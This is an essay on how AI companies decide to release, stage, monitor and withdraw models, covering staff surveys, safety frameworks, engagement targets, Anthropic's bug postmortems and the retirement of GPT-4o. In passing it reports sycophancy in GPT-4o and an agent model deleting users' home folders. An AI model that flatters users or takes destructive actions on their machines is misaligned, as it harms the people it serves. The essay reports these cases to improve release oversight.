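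The more serious objection is that employees are judging their own product. They may own shares, and a "yes" could create expensive obligations or delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for months. But employees can also be biased in the other direction. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. People who overrate a model should be more inclined to say it could replace a colleague, so a unanimous "no" from enthusiastic users is somewhat reassuring. Nobody has measured which bias is stronger among Anthropic's staff.

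The respondents also disagreed about how useful the models were, with estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranging from 30% to 700%. Some of this range must reflect differences in their jobs, but it also suggests that they had different ideas of what they were estimating.

After some staff gave more optimistic answers about what Opus 4.6 could do, Anthropic asked them to clarify, and none maintained that the model met the threshold. Checking whether people understood a question is sensible, but if a company questions only those whose answers would create obligations for it, it will miss misunderstandings in the other direction, and staff may learn which answers lead to a follow-up conversation. Anthropic should question a sample of people on both sides and publish their answers from before and after the follow-up.

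Staff opinion is still worth having, because few outsiders have used a new model for weeks on Anthropic's own research. An employee who gives a model a task soon learns whether the result works, and according to Kahneman and Klein, people can develop reliable intuitions from such quick feedback. To answer the survey question, staff must instead forecast what the model could do in three months with tools that don't exist yet, which is harder. They would probably give better evidence if Anthropic asked which tasks they had delegated to the model in the past week, how often they had to take over, and why. Outside researchers could then check a sample of those tasks.

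OpenAI has used more tests for the corresponding decision, but it still requires judgement. The company concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi lists five tests behind this conclusion, including diagnosing failed OpenAI experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. He thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with the overall experience of people using the model inside the company.

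### What the published frameworks require

Several published frameworks cover this kind of evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten in February 2026) are the companies' own rules for severe risks. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is also voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with binding law. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

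All four allow qualitative evidence. NIST's guidance comes closest to dealing with a tester who can't explain an objection. Organisations that follow it document the risks they cannot measure, consider how to track risks that have no metric, and decide explicitly whether a system should go ahead. They also involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. A company that followed this guidance could not leave a tester's unease out of the record just because nobody had a number for it, but it could still release the model.

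Companies that sign the EU code have to do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They also have to define levels of risk in advance, and they must not go ahead with a model whose risk they find unacceptable. Because these levels must be measurable, a vague concern can affect the decision only if it leads the company to take a measurement or leave a larger margin for error. The company must also explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable.

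Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews automated test results and more detailed studies, which can include work by outside experts, and then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. The evidence can conflict, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi reports that two leading experts found the model weak overall at devising biological threats, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Another evaluator, SecureBio, found both improvements and regressions. The group needs room for judgement because no formula could combine these findings until someone decided which evaluations to trust.

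In its 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to publishing regular Risk Reports, in which it uses all its evidence to argue how dangerous its models are. For some reports, it must bring in outside reviewers who have no major conflict of interest and can see nearly all of the text. These reviewers could address the main objection to the staff surveys by questioning how Anthropic chose its respondents and interpreted their answers.

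The frameworks would have been much less useful for the GPT-4o decision. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and the Responsible Scaling Policy is also about catastrophic risks. The EU code requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health. A model that reinforced delusions in many users might count as such a risk, but an irritating or mildly flattering manner almost certainly would not. For protection against faults like these, users depend mainly on the promises OpenAI made in May 2025, which are much less detailed than its rules for severe risks.

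None of the four frameworks lets an individual tester stop a release or requires the company to answer a tester's objection in writing. A good argument against an individual veto is that false alarms multiply as the number of testers grows. Requiring a written answer would be a much smaller burden on the company.

### Growth targets

The person who decides on a release may also have a target that the release would help them meet. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired a company in early 2023 to measure how often people used the product. Some colleagues asked why usage mattered, but two years later HH, the April 2025 update, won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to return.

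In October 2025, a few months after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a safer model, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told the Times that he said the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The December memo about making better use of user signals followed within weeks.

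OpenAI says in its defence that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that it also tracks return visits, as a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". This is partly right, since people abandon products that don't help them, and a model nobody returns to is probably not a good one.

OpenAI's own research gives a reason not to treat more use as better. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the product daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a product can have a high return rate while many of its returning users are doing badly.

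The memo's target of 5% growth in daily use makes it harder to justify withholding a flattering model, though it doesn't require anyone to release one. Suppose an A/B test suggests that a candidate will raise daily use by 1%. A manager who withholds it because testers feel uneasy gives up a fifth of the target. The manager can report that loss precisely but can't show how much harm the decision prevented.

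Commercial pressure doesn't always lead a company to release a model. The day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been especially welcome, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra while seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg. No public evidence shows that this timing affected the safety decision. Even so, a company can avoid questions about commercial influence by giving the final decision to someone whose pay and targets don't depend on the launch.

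Staff had raised concerns about engagement before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether Replika, an AI companion app, should be allowed to use the technology. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report how much Krueger's tests contributed. She later told them that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But the memos did not create a requirement that the people approving a ChatGPT update five years later address the same concern.

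### The Challenger launch

Objections can also fail to reach the person who decides. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold because they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints would not work properly. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. One of the engineers later testified that they had been asked to prove that the launch was unsafe. A seal failed and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' initial recommendation. It also found that the case against launching could have been stronger. The engineers and managers had looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, in which temperature seemed to make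 little difference. When the commission included flights without damage, it found problems in all four launches at 63°F or below, but in only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. This evidence already existed before the launch, and someone with the authority to delay it could have asked for it.

### A checklist for release decisions

A company can adopt the following rules without knowing what its next fault will be. It should agree on them before any results arrive.

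1. Name one person who decides, and make sure that this person's pay and targets don't depend on the launch date or on usage. A committee can advise, but the record should show who made the decision.
2. Have testers write down their objections, with the conversations that caused them. The decider should read the originals, because a summary can turn "it flatters people" into "some concerns about tone".
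3. List the kinds of fault that can block a release, including personality and honesty, and set thresholds for those the company can measure. For the others, state how long an objection stops the launch and who has to investigate it.
4. Record why the decider overruled an objection. "Users preferred the model" is an adequate reason only if users would have disliked the fault in question. The record should also state what evidence after the release would show that the objection was right.
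5. Let testers take a serious objection to someone outside the product team, such as a board committee, and don't penalise them for false alarms.
6. Give outside reviewers access to the candidate model, the scores and the written objections. For a model that could cause severe harm, they should report before the release. For routine updates, they could check a sample of past decisions each year. The company should not be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.
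7. Publish known regressions along with the thresholds that applied to them. If the company releases one model with a fault similar to one that stopped another, it should explain the difference.

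## Releasing in stages and reading complaints afterwards

A company can limit the damage from wrongly approving a model by releasing it to a few people first. It can then widen the release while watching for faults, and go back to the old version if it finds any.

### Widening a release step by step

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who opt in | Faults that experienced users recognise and can describe | Effects on people who would never volunteer |
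| A small random share of users | Common faults and changes in average behaviour | Slow effects, and rare faults that nobody counts |
| A larger random share | Rarer faults, and problems that appear only under heavy load | Effects that take longer than the stage lasts |
| Everyone | Faults in unusual combinations of user, device and server | The cause of any change, because no comparison group remains |

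Volunteers differ from later users in ways that matter for safety. Suppose people in serious distress make up 1% of all users but only 0.1% of volunteers. A random group of 1,000 users would include about ten such people, while 1,000 volunteers would include about one. A volunteer stage without problems is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe for distressed people.

At the next stage, the company should assign people at random and keep each person on one version, so that faults have time to develop over a conversation. With 500 million weekly users, even a 1% release would reach 5 million people, and a fault that harms one user in 1,000 would harm 5,000 of them. A first stage of 0.01%, or 50,000 people, is large enough to detect a doubling of a fairly rare harm if someone counts the cases.

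The company should write down the conditions for widening the release before the first stage begins. It might require a week at each stage, a sycophancy rate within the agreed limit, and no serious report still under investigation. The release should stay at its current stage until someone confirms that it has met the conditions.

Rolling back is quick only if the company has prepared for it. Engineers need to keep the old version running, check that it can use memories saved under the new one, and practise the switch on a small share of traffic. Someone who can authorise a rollback has to be available at weekends. Even then, a rollback can take about a day, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

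### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse responses. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become more frequent and persistent, so Anthropic investigated and found three bugs in the systems that run its models. The models had not changed, so even a perfect review of them would have missed the bugs.

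The first bug began on 5 August. It initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model take in much longer texts. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which sent more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many messages. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of poor responses while others noticed nothing.

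The second bug came from a configuration error made on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Anthropic introduced the third bug while fixing an older one. In December 2024 it had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and had added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it released what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most probable words. Whether the new bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail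 the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the second or third bug affected.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally tries changes on small "canary" groups first. It says that its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

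Averages can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose users dislike 10% of normal responses and 30% of responses from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate of disliked responses rises only to 10.16%. A comparison with the old system would need about 555,000 responses from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 16% of requests were affected, about 1,600 from each would be enough. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 60 responses from each type. Developers should therefore break down quality results by server type and hardware as well as by model.

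The bugs were harder to diagnose because they overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. An engineer who suspected the routing error would have found users whose requests had gone to the right servers but whose replies contained Thai characters. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

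Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added tests for unexpected characters, and replaced the fast method with an exact one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and build better tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

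Seven months later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026), Anthropic traced another month of complaints to three changes to Claude Code and related products.

| In effect | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | Faster but less intelligent responses |
| 26 March to 10 April | Removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the removal every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
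| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep messages short | Worse code |

Again, several faults affected different users at different times, and neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced them at first. An internal experiment and an unrelated display change made the memory bug harder for staff to see.

The first change was a different kind of mistake, which more sensitive tests would not have prevented. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. The company judged this a good trade, but it underestimated how much users would mind the loss of intelligence.

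The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The company now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and have more staff use the public version. For changes that might make the model less intelligent, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the company treats it as safe. Anthropic had already mentioned canary groups in its 2025 account, so the problem seems to have been that it did not apply such precautions strictly enough to every change.

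Some of these faults came from attempts to improve something else, so a repair needs its own release review. OpenAI's update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, is another example. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the version of 29 October was meant to flatter less and give shorter answers. On all six of OpenAI's measures, it made more factual errors than the version released three weeks earlier, though fewer than the August model. Its score on OpenAI's mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 1 point for the new version's score. If the earlier score has the same standard error, the fall is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real.

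### An alarm for complaints

Anthropic took weeks to recognise the complaints of August 2025 as a sign of a fault. A company can respond sooner if it decides in advance how many complaints should start an investigation. Suppose it usually gets 20 a day. If complaints arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

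where X is the number of complaints in a day and λ is the average, here 20. Adding up the probabilities for 35 and above gives 0.0015. An alarm at 35 would therefore go off by chance on about one day in 670, or once every 22 months. An alarm at 30 would go off by chance about eight times a year.

The higher threshold is slow to detect moderate faults. If a fault raises the average to 30 complaints a day, the alarm at 35 has a 20% chance of going off on any given day and a 68% chance within five days. A weekly total works better for a fault of this size. An alarm at 175 complaints a week would go off by chance about once in eight years and would have a 99% chance of detecting the fault in its first full week. A company can use both, since the daily alarm catches sudden large jumps sooner.

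In practice, complaints are not independent. When a post about a model's supposed decline spreads, people who had ignored a bad answer may report it, and others may blame the model for ordinary mistakes. Suppose such publicity doubles the average number of complaints to 40 on one day in 20. The daily alarm will go off on 81% of those days, or about 15 false alarms a year. Coordinated posting has the same effect, and the count will also rise as the number of users grows, even if the product stays the same.

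A staged release can avoid much of this problem. If users are randomly split into two equal groups, one with the old version and one with the new, publicity should raise complaints in both. If there is no real difference between the versions, each complaint is equally likely to come from either group. In that case, the chance that 28 or more of 40 complaints come from the group with the new version is about 0.8%, whether or not publicity has doubled the total. The comparison is less reliable if people know which version they have, because a viral complaint about the new one may raise complaints only among its users.

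### Who complains

The number of complaint posts is a poor measure of how many people have a problem. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a study of 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from users protesting against the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. An alarm triggered by the number of complaints should therefore count each account only once.

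The people who complain most may be the first to notice a real fault. Before Anthropic published its explanation in April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD had analysed thousands of Claude Code sessions and concluded that the model was reasoning less deeply, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, attributed recent changes mainly to product choices, including a new default for how much computing power Claude used per task. But Laurenzo dated the decline to the start of the year, and the earliest change Anthropic identified was in March, so its account does not explain everything she reported. By the time Anthropic published its explanation, it had lost some users' trust. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and complaints from users who felt "gaslit".

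Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Heavy users can help a company identify a fault, but the company needs a random sample of conversations to learn how common the fault is.

Complaints can be justified even when an investigation finds nothing. In October 2025, after users complained that OpenAI's coding agent had got worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large cause, only smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour. The following January, an outside developer writing as johnzfitch reported a regression that had been in the product since 1 October, as he recounts in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The investigation had missed this regression, which may explain only a few of the earlier complaints.

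### Whether a company can take a release back

OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update easily because people had used it for only a few days. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. About 27% of the posts Lai studied expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user called it "my partner in my creative business".

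OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within 24 hours of removing it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had used the feedback to improve the personality of later models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

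That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, since free users could not choose it. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* found 6,270 accounts that used #keep4o in original posts between August 2025 and March 2026. The protesters were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but they may also have been a small share of those who minded losing the model.

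Two weeks' notice did not prevent a backlash. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* found that posting peaked around the February retirement, not the sudden removal in August. But the way a company withdraws a model may affect how people react. In Lai's data, 52% of posts that described the change as forced or imposed also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Only 31 posts were in the first group, so this is weak evidence. Letting users keep the old model temporarily might reduce the anger. OpenAI offers this option to businesses and educational institutions, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

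However, a withdrawal can be right even if it causes a backlash. GPT-4o was sycophantic, and some of the qualities that made people fight to keep it may also have made it harmful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regarded this kind of attachment as a safety concern in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's withdrawal. A company should therefore settle doubts about a model's personality early in a release, before many people grow attached to it.

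A rollback also cannot undo harm that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users had given the model full access to their computer without the usual protections. The model would try to change the setting that identifies the user's home folder, then delete the folder by mistake. Going back to GPT-5.5 would have prevented further deletions but would not have recovered any files. For models that can act on a user's computer, a company should therefore widen permissions in stages too, and allow deletion without confirmation only after the model has worked safely under tighter limits.
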